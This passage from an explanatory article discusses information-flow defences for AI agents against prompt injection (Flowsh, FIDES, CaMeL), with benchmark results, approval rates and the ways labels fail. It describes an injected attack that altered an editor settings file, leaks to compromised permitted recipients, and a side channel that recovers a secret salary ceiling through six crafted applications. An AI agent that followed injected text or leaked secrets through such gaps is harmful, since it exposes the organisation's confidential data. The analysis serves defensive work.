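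The list of common sites did fairly well here, because the only attack that got past it changed a settings file in the user's code editor and sent nothing out. But a company that needs a guarantee without approvals would have to choose between the systems in the last two rows, of which Flowsh completed more tasks.

Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs that did not mix untrusted text with secret data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27, so a person still has to make many of the decisions in tasks that mix the two, such as Ines's question.

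The test used an ideal approver who refused every action influenced by an attack and approved all the others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve about 93 percent of the requests they see in Claude Code. Flowsh might help by asking less often. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first request concerned the attack, so the user would not already have clicked through several harmless ones. The researchers have not tested whether this leads people to make better decisions.

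On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh reduced approvals from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task, but the share of tasks completed fell from 77.5 to 67.8 percent. Completed tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer across the two task sets.

These results come from benchmarks, so they do not show how much work a company's staff would lose. But a simple form of the idea is already in commercial use. Anthropic's web tool checks where an address came from to determine whether to open it, much as CaMeL checks a value's origin before a tool call.

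### Where labels fail

The guarantees hold only if the labels are right. In the AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. FIDES therefore started with a complete list of injection points, which a real company would not have. Flowsh gives everything from one web server the same label, so it treats a colleague's code and a stranger's bug report on GitHub as equally trustworthy. If a company copies labels from its access-control lists, it also copies the mistakes in them. For example, if a manager accidentally shared redundancy plans with all staff, the label would list all staff as permitted readers, and the assistant could send the plans to any of them.

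Even when labels are accurate, their restrictions can build up until the agent is allowed to send almost nothing. Each join can remove permitted readers but never add one. If Ines's assistant reads ten documents that she shares with ten different teams, she may be the only person allowed to see the answer, even if it uses just one of the documents. Flowsh makes this worse by treating a file as read whenever a command opens it. A search for meeting rooms that also opened the salary file would produce a list of rooms with the salary file's restrictions. Tracking the data inside each program would be more precise, but Kim and colleagues expect it to be slower and to need separate work for each programming language.

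A permitted recipient may also be the attacker. The label still allows the assistant to send Ravi the salary file if he wants to sell it or if somebody has taken over his account. Labels for web addresses have the same weakness that undermined Superhuman's list. A policy that lets the assistant send company files to the Google Docs domain would also let it send them to a stranger's form there.

Finally, an agent can reveal a secret through what it does, without copying it anywhere. Suppose Ines tells her assistant to invite applicants to an interview if they ask for no more than the pay ceiling in the salary file. The assistant compares the two figures, and the policy lets it act on the yes-or-no result. An applicant who gets an invitation learns that the ceiling is at least as high as the figure they gave. If the ceiling is a whole number of thousands between £30,000 and £93,000, there are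 64 possibilities. Someone who sends six applications under different names can halve the range each time and find the exact figure, because $2^6 = 64$.

FIDES does not claim to prevent this. Its guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers the direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the order or choice of actions, their timing, or the size of messages. A stricter guarantee, non-interference, would cover the agent's choices, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical. After reading a secret, the agent could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see, so Ines's assistant could not invite anyone.
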